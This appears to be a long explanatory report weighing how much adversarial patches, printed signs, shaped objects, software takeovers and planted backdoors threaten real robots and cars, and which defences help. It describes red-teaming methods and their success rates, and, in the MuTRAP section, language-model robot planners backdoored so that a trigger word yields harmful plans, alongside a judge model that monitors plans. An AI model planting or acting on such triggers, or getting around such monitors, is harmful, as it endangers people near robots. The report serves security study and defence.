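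Even if π0.5 resists every patch designed on PaliGemma, attackers could target a company's fine-tuned version of π0.5 with patches designed on π0.5 itself, which is much more closely related to that version than PaliGemma is. When Fu and colleagues tested this kind of attack with OpenVLA, a patch designed on the general model caused at least 99% failures in all four versions fine-tuned for LIBERO, while random noise caused 25% to 49%. None of these studies measured how well a patch designed on the general π0.5 model works after the model is fine-tuned.

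## Whether attacks work on physical robots and vehicles

Nearly all the patch results so far come from simulators, and in several of them the researchers pasted the patch into the camera image. Outside a simulator, printing changes the colours, the camera moves as it records the pattern, and other software may ignore a brief mistake. Even so, researchers have caused errors in the sign-recognition systems of cars sold to the public, frozen a real robot arm and made a real walking robot lose its balance. But in each case, they either had access that an outsider would lack or measured an effect less serious than a dangerous movement.

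### The early dispute over stop signs

The first printed attacks worked in photographs taken from one short distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car approaches a stop sign, so the pattern changes size from frame to frame. They had full access to an object detector and a classifier of cropped traffic signs. They printed 520 small stop signs, a quarter of them unaltered, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign.

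At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The attack made almost no difference at that distance, but the detector was also missing most of the unaltered signs, so this was a weak test. One attack on the classifier became more effective with distance. At 1.5 metres, the classifier recognised 7% of the altered signs, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues thought this attack's coarser pattern was easier for the camera to pick up from farther away.

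They had designed all these attacks on single digital images, without allowing for distance, and they asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Anish Athalye and others did so in work published in 2018, by searching for the surface changes that worked best on average across many simulated views of an object. Suppose one pattern lowers a model's confidence by 60 points from one distance and not at all from nine others, while a coarser pattern lowers it by 20 points from all ten. The averages are 6 and 20, so the search keeps the coarser pattern. Kevin Eykholt and others used a similar idea to make physical stop signs that a classifier mislabelled.

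Eykholt's group cropped each sign out of the video before classifying it, whereas a car first has to find the sign. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that a standard detector still found their signs. But in the same paper, five months after their sceptical one, Lu's group also fooled that detector. They used its parameters and videos of a camera approaching stop signs to design three patterns, all of which worked reliably when inserted digitally into other videos. When they printed the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third worked better, but it was much more conspicuous, and a tree behind the sign may have helped by reducing the contrast.

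These early results showed that changes in distance and angle make attacks harder but don't prevent them. The attacks caused only missed or mislabelled objects, and no car acted on the mistakes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

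### From a missed sign to a car that doesn't stop

An attack's success rate on single frames can be misleading, because a car's software normally doesn't act on single frames. A program called a tracker keeps a record of each detected object and deletes it only after the detector has missed the object for a set number of frames in a row. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The chance of hiding the sign throughout a given run of frames long enough to reach the tracker's limit is $0.9^6\approx 53\%$ if the limit is 6 frames, but only $0.9^{40}\approx 1.5\%$ if it is 40. Misses in real video tend to cluster, so these numbers are only a guide.

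Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published attacks, all designed using the detectors' parameters. They filmed full-size printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often each of four detectors found them. They then used those detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. Averaged over distance, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

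Distance explains much of this result. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker had recorded it before the car had to brake.

However, when Wang and colleagues redesigned two of the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the car must decide to brake, violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed, with ten runs for each setting. At 35 miles per hour, one redesigned attack caused violations in about 98% of runs across several trackers and braking strengths. The group also tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with an earlier published pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

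So an attack's success on single frames can greatly overstate the danger, but an attacker who knows how the car uses its detector can make up much of the difference. Both findings depend on simulated driving, since the physical part of the experiment went no further than filming the signs.

### Four cars on the roof of a car park

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the same laboratory's tests of commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed sticker patterns using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove past altered stop signs and speed-limit signs at 5 miles per hour in bright sun. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to display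 the sign when the driver needed it.

The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three attack methods, two public detectors and five pairings of a car with a sign, running each combination three times. Only two combinations worked, and both fooled the same car's stop-sign reader in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7% (6 of 90 runs), compared with the average of 51.6% that the attacks' inventors had reported for transfer between models. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed in all 30 of its runs.

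Three runs are too few to show that a particular combination never works. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, so these attacks can't have worked often on most of the cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is one reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered it after 60 seconds. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed throughout the approach. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and let $f_j$ be the chance that the attack succeeds in stretch $j$. The chance of hiding a real sign, and the chance of making the car register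 a fake one, are then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If a car remembers every sign it detects, hiding a real sign becomes harder and planting a fake one becomes easier, because the attacker must succeed in every stretch to hide a sign but in only one to plant a fake. With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, the attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time but plants a fake one 97% of the time.

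The researchers applied a version of this formula to detection rates they had measured with printed signs. For attacks that transferred to other public models, the average success rate for hiding a sign fell from 39% to 13%. One method for planting fake signs reached a 64% success rate by the same calculation. The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it may underestimate the success of hiding attacks that tend to succeed or fail for a whole approach. The tests on the four cars did not include fake signs, which are more worrying than hidden signs for a car with memory.

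Besides memory, differences between the commercial models and the public detectors probably matter. The one car without this kind of memory resisted all 18 attack runs, while the car that the attacks fooled does remember signs, though four cars are too few to draw much from this. The successful attacks only removed a symbol from the dashboard, and a driver could still see the sign and stop.

### Objects that both a camera and a lidar miss

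Many driverless cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Combining them should help against stickers, which change an object's colours but hardly affect the laser measurements. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, altered an object's shape instead, which affects both sensors. They used the parameters of a public camera model and of the perception models in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

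In digital tests on 100 road scenes, an attack counted as successful only if the camera model and the lidar model both missed the object. This is a strict test because no rule for combining the two outputs could then recover the object. A traffic cone designed to be slightly misshapen passed the test in every scene. Random dents of about the same size passed in only 8% of scenes, so the success came from the designed shape and not simply from damage to the cone. Objects designed for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, though some of the pairs shared a model.

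The physical tests were smaller. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar around a 3D-printed adversarial cube 75 centimetres wide. The lidar model detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary cube. Neighbouring frames from one drive show almost the same scene, so the 108 frames amount to far fewer independent trials. The test also did not include the camera.

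After losing access to the car, Cao and colleagues tested both sensors on a model road, with a cone about one seventh of its full size. The designed cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions, compared with only one for the ordinary cone. At full scale, these positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. According to the researchers, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs 7 metres to brake, so the miniature test covers only distances at which it would be too late to stop at that speed.

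The collisions happened only in a simulator, where a car running Apollo hit the cone designed for the attack in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. The physical tests give good evidence that one object can defeat both kinds of sensor if the attacker has the models, but much less evidence that a real car would fail to stop.

### Small research cars

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a March 2026 test of attacks on complete but small vehicles. The two low-cost research cars followed a marked track at one to two metres per second. A neural network chose a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steered towards it. The researchers recorded steering, computing time and frame rate during 13-second runs.

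Most of these attacks assume that an intruder has already broken into the car's software and has the model's parameters. Such an intruder can alter the camera frames before they reach the network or overwrite the steering command directly. Overwriting the command caused large steering errors with almost no computation, so an intruder with this much access hardly needs an adversarial example. One of the image attacks also slowed the car's computer, which had to calculate a new image change during driving, so the delay may have caused some of the steering errors in that test.

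Only one attack came from outside the car. In that test on a real vehicle, a projector cast false lane lines onto the road, and the car steered well away from its normal course. The attacker needs no access to the software. But the projected lines also looked real to people, so the test provides little evidence about weaknesses specific to neural networks.

### A textured ball and a printed patch

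Tests on robot arms come closer to a complete attack because the arm has to perform a physical task while the designed object is in view. The first patches to make a VLA fail on a real arm required access to the policy's weights. The attacks in two papers from August and September 2026 required less access.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a patterned ball with a three-centimetre radius, which they call a universal adversarial object. They tested it on π0 and on RDT, a diffusion policy for two-armed robots. They ran both policies repeatedly in a simulator while refining the pattern, but didn't use either policy's parameters. An attacker would need a copy of the policy, or a very similar one, to refine a pattern this way.

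In simulation, the ball lowered average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the policy and how cluttered the scene was. The real robot attempted five of the 13 simulated tasks, and the drops there were somewhat smaller. The table gives average success rates on those five tasks, with uncluttered scenes in the simulator.

| Policy | Setting | No ball | With the ball | Drop in points |
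|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | simulated | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 |
| RDT | real robot | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 |
| π0 | simulated | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 |
| π0 | real robot | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 |

These effects are large but hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball of the same size. In simulations by Liu, Lin and others, a patch of random noise under the target object lowered π0's success rate by 17 percentage points, so much of the drop that Yang and colleagues found might come from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

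The paper also doesn't report the number of real trials, and its real-robot results are surprisingly regular. For all ten combinations of policy and task, the drop on the real robot is within one percentage point of 82% of the simulated drop. Even with 50 trials in each condition, chance alone would typically move each drop by about nine points. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment and publish its trial counts before anyone relies on the exact figures.

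Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, designed patches that look like ordinary pictures. One method used a policy's weights, and the other used only the movements the policy chose in response to test images. They printed a patch and placed it in the camera's view while a real arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. In other demonstrations, the patch made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have.

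Inserting and removing the patch within one run is a good way to rule out a broken robot or a bad starting position as the cause of failure, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary picture would have the same effect. Han and colleagues tested that in the simulator, where OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of trials with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture, and at least 79% with their designed patches. They label some of these simulator results "physical" because they designed the patches on a model trained with recordings of real robots. On the real arm, they demonstrated the attack on one task and reported no success rate.

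In both papers, the main physical outcome was a failed task, and neither paper measured contact with people or excessive force. A frozen arm is a nuisance in a kitchen but could be serious during surgery. The unwanted forward movement is more worrying because it could endanger someone standing in front of the arm.

### Making a walking robot lose its balance

A walking robot can fall after a mistake that a robot arm would survive. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the controller of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had rarely failed when a winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition held in caves and tunnels.

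The researchers trained a second neural network, by trial and error in a simulator, to make the robot fall. This required no knowledge of how the controller had been trained. But in the physical test, the second network could change the robot's speed commands and orientation estimate, which an outsider normally can't do. It could add at most half a metre per second to a command and three degrees to an angle, and could change both only gradually.

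The real robot kept walking with errors of up to two degrees, but with errors of up to three degrees it lost its balance on flat ground, and the researchers stopped the test just before it fell. The simulator had predicted both results. Shi and colleagues show the robot's behaviour at these limits but don't report how many real trials they ran. Of the real-machine experiments described here, this one came closest to a dangerous motion, and it also assumed an attacker with some of the deepest access.

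An error of three degrees is not large for this robot, whose orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much during ordinary indoor walking. The attack does damage because the attacking network chooses three speed commands and three angles 50 times a second, and each small push can build on the motion that the last one caused. That is 300 numbers every second, which gives the attacker many values to adjust even though the controller doesn't take images as input. Within the same limits, changing only the commands or only the orientation estimate never made the simulated robot fall.

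Random testing missed this kind of weakness. In 1,000 simulated trials with random pushes, a simpler controller never fell, while a trained adversary using pushes of the same strength made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated robot with a joystick. Three succeeded, and the best of them took four seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a trained adversary.

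An intruder who controls the speed commands could just walk the robot into a wall, so the attack is probably more useful to the robot's developers, who can use it to find rare failures before they happen in a tunnel. After Shi and colleagues trained the controller further with the attacks included, it withstood new ones with errors of up to five degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot.

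### What a decisive test would look like

Published studies do not yet fully establish that an object designed for an attack can make a robot or vehicle move dangerously. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that most driving research tests one module in isolation, and that attacks on complete driving systems in closed loop have received very little study. A decisive test would combine a printed object with the machine's own sensors, complete software and real movements in a single trial.

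A car test would need a closed track, a soft dummy pedestrian and a system that controls the brakes at ordinary road speeds. A robot arm could be tested on a household task beside a padded dummy hand that measures force. Before the first trial, the researchers would write down what counts as dangerous, such as crossing the stop line or pressing on the hand with more than a stated force. If the arm only stalled, they would record a failed task rather than a dangerous outcome.

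The test would need the same kinds of control as the patch studies, including a rearranged copy of the designed pattern. The trials would run in random order, and the person judging the outcomes would not know which object was in use. If the rearranged pattern led to a dangerous movement in 10% of trials and the designed one in 30%, about 60 trials with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three trials with each, the number in the tests of commercial cars, would detect only an attack that almost always works.

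Attackers with different levels of access would again take part separately, this time including one who buys the same machine and watches how it responds. Each should be allowed to redesign the attack after a first failure, because redesign changed the stop-sign result from no violations to about 70%.

Keeping the weights secret would be a useful defence if only the attacker who had them could cause a dangerous movement. If the rearranged pattern did as much harm as the designed one, developers would first need to make the machine cope with unfamiliar objects. If none of the attackers could cause a dangerous movement on several different machines, the sceptics of 2017 would have been largely right that such patterns matter little on the road, even though they were wrong to doubt that the patterns exist.

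## Whether attackers would target the model or the software around it

Even if a printed object can make a robot move dangerously, an attacker may have an easier way to do it. In 2026, researchers showed that strangers could take control of several commercial robots without a password, and someone who controls the motors doesn't need to manipulate the camera's input. Many security practitioners therefore give adversarial examples a low priority. The counterargument is that a printed pattern has advantages over breaking into the software.

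### Attackers choose the cheapest method

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued from the practitioners' side that attackers pick the easiest way to reach their goal, and that fooling a model is rarely the whole goal. The title refers to the gradient of the model's loss, which most white-box attacks calculate to find the most harmful change to an input.

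The evidence came from the web rather than from robots. A security company supplied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left its learned detector uncertain. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks. This fits the view that ordinary distribution shift causes more trouble than designed changes. But the collection included only pages near the decision boundary, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had designed and the detector had confidently accepted as safe.

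Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's working time. Of 88 papers on such attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted labour.

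A simple formula shows what a fair comparison would need. Suppose an attack costs $F$ to develop and $c$ to use once, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Over $n$ attempts, the expected cost per success is about

$$\frac{F/n+c}{p}$$

A software flaw and a printed pattern can both have a high $F$ and a low $c$, so the choice between them depends heavily on reliability. Stickers that researchers tested on four commercial cars worked in 6.7% of runs. A software attack that cost the same to develop and use but always worked would cost one fifteenth as much per success. Someone who only wants to stop a robot can cover its camera for almost nothing.

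### Taking over a humanoid by Bluetooth

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. One worked within Bluetooth range. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an official record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classifies that flaw as missing authentication, meaning the robot accepted important commands without checking who sent them.

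*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the $20,000 G1 robot. An intruder could spy through its cameras or switch off its collision detection, which is dangerous because the robot weighs about 40 kilograms. A compromised G1 could also attack other G1s nearby, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

Other robots took less work to attack. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and a colleague bought a Unitree robot dog, spent seven days on it together and found two ways to take it over. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* covers a larger robot dog that armed forces use. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras and steer it without logging in.

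These attacks don't depend on how a neural network responds to an image, but they can still help someone attack the network. Laflamme says an intruder could replace the G1's onboard AI models. A person who breaks into a robot they own could presumably also copy its models and use the weights to design visual patterns to fool other robots of the same type. A later software update wouldn't remove those copies. Developers who rely on keeping their weights secret therefore also rely on the security of the robot's ordinary software.

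Software flaws are also becoming easier to find. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch*, describes flaws that generally available AI models found in products no company still maintains, in tests the security company Forescout ran on a limited budget. The difference in difficulty between attacking the software and attacking the model may not widen, because AI could also make adversarial patterns easier to design and it helps manufacturers find flaws first, although discontinued robots have no manufacturer to repair them.

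### What a database of flaws can count

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the first figures. Of 1,134 assessed records, 79% described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight described flaws that required touching the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, about two thirds described flaws that could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user.

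Modern Robotics & A.I. gives no figure for the share that concerns learned components. The database separates AI software from robots, but a flaw in AI software need not be a flaw in a model. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) traces Laflamme's other G1 flaw partly to a file-handling error in the robot's chatbot service, and software without a model, such as a photo album, could have the same error. To count weaknesses in learned components, someone would have to pick out the records of flaws that a developer could fix only by changing a model's weights.

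Even a share close to zero would be weak evidence that models are safe. Flaw databases mostly list errors in particular versions of a product that a later version can correct. OpenVLA's sensitivity to adversarial patches isn't a coding error of this kind, and researchers have reported it in papers instead. The database shows that ordinary flaws are plentiful, but not how they compare with weaknesses in models.

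### The advantages of a printed pattern

Those who think attackers would target the model say that a printed pattern needs no network access and leaves no trace in the software. They add that the pattern works on every robot that shares the model, and that a normal update can't fix the weakness.

A demonstration at CYBERSEC 2026, a security conference in Taiwan, supports the point about network access. iThome's news report *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog that the security company VicOne had trained to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When staff held a flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists instead. Anyone could read the words, so the demonstration shows that the model responded to text in the scene, but not that it was vulnerable to designed patterns. VicOne sells robot security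 and helped build the flaw database.

Attacks with designed patterns have needed more preparation:

| Attack | Needed beforehand | Needed during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the G1 | a robot to study and about three months | Bluetooth range | full control |
| Takeover of the Vision 60 | knowledge of the missing login | connection to the robot's Wi-Fi | control of movement and cameras |
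| First patches against OpenVLA | the policy's weights | a patch in the camera's view | up to 43% failures on a real robot |
| Patterned ball against π0 | a copy of the policy to run in a simulator | a ball on the table | success on a real robot fell from 60% to 28% |
| Stickers on traffic signs | two public detectors | access to the sign | 6 successes in 90 runs on commercial cars |

All five also require someone or something to be near the robot, so not needing network access is less of an advantage for a pattern than it sounds. It matters most against a robot that has no wireless connection or has well-protected software.

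A pattern would be harder to trace than a software intrusion mainly when the robot discards its camera images. A pattern leaves no login record or malicious program, but it does leave a printed object, and it appears in any images the robot saves. An intruder with full control may be able to delete the robot's logs.

Sharing a model lets one pattern affect many robots, at least in simulation, where a patch designed on the general OpenVLA model defeated all four fine-tuned versions. Transfer mostly failed on the four commercial cars. Ordinary software flaws can reach many more robots, because an attacker using a pattern would have to put a copy in front of each one. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a single Bluetooth flaw from 2025 that affected two robot dogs and two humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark robot vacuums that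 let an attacker use a digital certificate taken from one machine to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found it saw about 674,000 serial numbers in one region that appeared to have the relevant function, though he took control only of a vacuum he had bought.

The claim about updates is the best supported. Shark's manufacturer fixed the certificate problem on its own servers, so owners had nothing to install. Unitree blocked one step of the G1 attack, also on its servers, before Laflamme published, and a September update reportedly blocks the rest, though he hasn't checked it. A company can also send its robots new model weights, which may defeat a particular pattern, but the attacker can then design another. But many ordinary flaws also stay open. Only half of the 255 robot records had confirmed evidence of a fix, and INCIBE knew of no fix for the Vision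 60.

An attacker who wants control of a robot would therefore usually do better exploiting a software flaw, as long as such flaws remain this common. A pattern that fools the model makes more sense against a well-maintained robot, or for someone who wants the failure to look like an accident. If manufacturers fix the easily exploited software flaws, attacks on models will become relatively more attractive.

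### Weaknesses that someone plants

The weaknesses in learned components described so far arise unintentionally from ordinary training, and an attacker has to find them. A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants by interfering with training so that the model behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models that plan tasks for robots. In their set-up, a general language model runs on a central server, and each robot has a small set of additional parameters tuned for its own tasks. The attacker supplies the tuning data or has access to the tuning process, but can't alter the central model or the robot. The robot's planner can therefore be compromised even when the central model is trustworthy.

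Backdoored planners built on seven different language models produced the attacker's harmful plan in at least 97% of tests when the instruction contained a trigger word, and safe plans at least 99% of the time when it didn't. In simulated household tasks without triggers, the five planners tested succeeded about two to seven percentage points more often on average with the backdoor than without it, so a buyer who compared success rates would have had no reason to reject the backdoored versions. In a laboratory demonstration, a real robot arm asked to serve an apple picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand because the request contained a made-up trigger word.

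The attacker still needs a way to put the trigger into the robot's instructions. They must also have influenced the tuning beforehand, which the designer of a printed patch doesn't have to do.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes using a second language model as a judge to check a plan before the robot carries it out. The system removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then the judge assesses one action at a time while keeping a record of what has changed. The record matters because each step of a harmful plan can look innocent on its own, as when a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup and later serves coffee in it.

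Checking plans step by step helped the weaker judges. Phi-4 caught only 51% of harmful plans when it read each plan as a whole, but substantially more when it checked each step. Stronger judges began to flag too many safe plans. Grok-3-mini caught about 95% of harmful plans either way, but the share of its alarms that were false rose from 7% to 31%. Harmful plans should be far rarer in a home than in the test set, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of alarms there. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might do better.

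Altaweel and colleagues tested the judge on plans into which they had inserted harmful steps, not on output from the backdoored planners. Such a judge can flag a harmful plan without identifying the cause, so it could catch both planted behaviour and ordinary errors. But it needs a written plan, and a VLA such as OpenVLA outputs only movements.

Anyone who buys a pretrained model faces both the weaknesses that ordinary training produces and the risk of a planted trigger. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, outsiders can search the public model for weaknesses that survive fine-tuning. The buyer also rarely knows everything that went into the training data or everyone who handled the model, and so can't rule out a planted trigger. Training a new model from scratch on trusted data would avoid a planted trigger, but the new model would still have the weaknesses that ordinary training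 produces.

### Crimes, pranks and demonstrations

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They presented that result in February 2023, so it doesn't cover robots sold since then. They also considered whether real attackers compute gradients and concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network-intrusion detectors, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others instead of reporting a new search.

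Cases that people describe as real attacks are often research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. One category in the review covers academics who attacked realistic or even live systems without malice, so it was unclear who would want to do the same with malicious intent.

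Few of the robot cases are known to have been hostile attacks. Unitree paid Laflamme a bounty for his G1 work, VicOne staged its flyer attack at a conference, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes a hostile case, in which a remote hacker made Ecovacs robot vacuums broadcast obscenities and racial slurs. This was harassment or a nasty prank, and the hacker didn't need to fool a neural network. Recorded Future, which sells threat monitoring, considers a major incident involving AI-controlled robots almost certain within ten years. Its forecast covers hijacking by any method, so it doesn't indicate whether attackers are more likely to target the model or the software.

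Investigators could determine whether attackers targeted the model or the software around it if manufacturers saved the camera images, model version, motor commands and login records from the minutes before a suspicious failure. They could check the login records for an intruder and replay the images through the same model. They could then cut up and rearrange any suspicious pattern in the images and replay them again. If only the intact pattern produced the wrong action, its design would be the likely cause.

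They would also need enough cases. If investigators examined $N$ representative attacks on robots and found no adversarial examples, the true share could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{N\,d}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level, where $d$ is the chance that they would recognise an adversarial example if there were one. With 300 attacks and perfect recognition, the limit is 1%. If they would recognise only one in ten, because most robots had discarded their images, it is 10%.

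## Whether training, certificates and detectors can remove the weakness

A manufacturer can defend a robot's model by retraining it on attacked inputs, trying to prove that no attack within some limit changes the output, or installing an attack detector. All these approaches have worked in published tests, but the results are hard to compare because a defence that withstands one patch may fail once the attacker redesigns the patch.

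### Defences that failed against informed attackers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making the network's gradient useless, for instance with a rounding step whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The decision boundary was still close to the images, but the usual attacks couldn't find it. Adaptive attacks that accounted for the useless gradients defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

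Inventors of defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks of their own, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others broke all 13 published defences they examined, even though the inventors had tried to test them in this way. No single method worked on every defence, so Tramèr's group had to tailor its attacks. An inventor who fails to break a defence with one adaptive attack therefore has only weak evidence that it is secure.

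*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful defence that comes without a proof. It has lasted better than most defences, but it has a drawback.

### What adversarial training costs a robot

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. For a robot, the pattern of the extra errors also matters. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, define three patterns. A transient error is a wrong output for one input when the network is right for all slightly different inputs. A systematic error affects every input, as when a car always steers a little too far left. A conditional error affects one kind of situation, such as driving forward near an obstacle, while the average error elsewhere stays low. The next camera frame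 may correct a transient error, but a conditional error can stop a robot at the same doorway every time.

They also extended adversarial training to any set of inputs that a developer wants to make safe:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x\in D_j}L(\theta,x,z_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $D_j$ is a set of inputs, $z_j$ is the output the developer requires for all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how much this requirement counts. For example, $D_j$ could contain every laser scan with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres away in a certain direction, and $z_j$ could be any movement except forward.

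The paper proves that the average error of a network trained this way is no larger inside these sets than outside them. Training stops only when the worst loss inside every set is below a threshold $\delta$, and the proof assumes that the ordinary training loss stays above $\delta$. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, so the robot tests are better evidence.

The robot in those tests follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognises the hand gestures that switch it on and off, and another uses 541 laser distance measurements to choose one of seven movements. The researchers ran each network through seven scenarios.

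| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Result in the seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | ordinary | 98.4% | 2 wrong switches |
| Gestures | adversarial, budget 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 wrong switches |
| Gestures | adversarial, budget 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 wrong switches |
| Following | ordinary | 84.7% | completed 7 |
| Following | safety sets, mildest | 76.8% | completed 5 |
| Following | safety sets, stricter | 73.4% | completed 4 |
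| Following | safety sets, strictest | 53.2% | completed none |

The 18 wrong switches were spread across all seven scenarios, which suggests the errors were transient. With the two milder safety sets, the following network failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where it had learned not to drive forward, so these errors were conditional. The network with ordinary training was the only one to complete every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it. Seven scenarios are a small test, though the following network's results worsened at every step.

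Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods had eased this tradeoff. They trained 456 models, using larger networks, vision transformers and several changes to the training procedure. In a driving simulator, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions like those in the training data. When adversarial training used the larger attack budgets, no network drove safely. Adversarial training is meant to protect networks against deliberately altered inputs, but it also caused more crashes in ordinary autumn scenes, which the training data did not include.

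The researchers concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but one of their results is more encouraging. The best gesture network with ordinary training correctly classified 94.1% of newly collected images, but only 0.8% of validation images under attack at 8/255. Their largest vision transformer, with 304 million parameters and an improved form of adversarial training, scored 88.9% on the new images and 89.7% under attack. It was about five points less accurate than the first network but far more robust. However, the researchers tested it against a single, fairly simple attack, and its accuracy on new images is just below the 90% they consider necessary for a physical robot.

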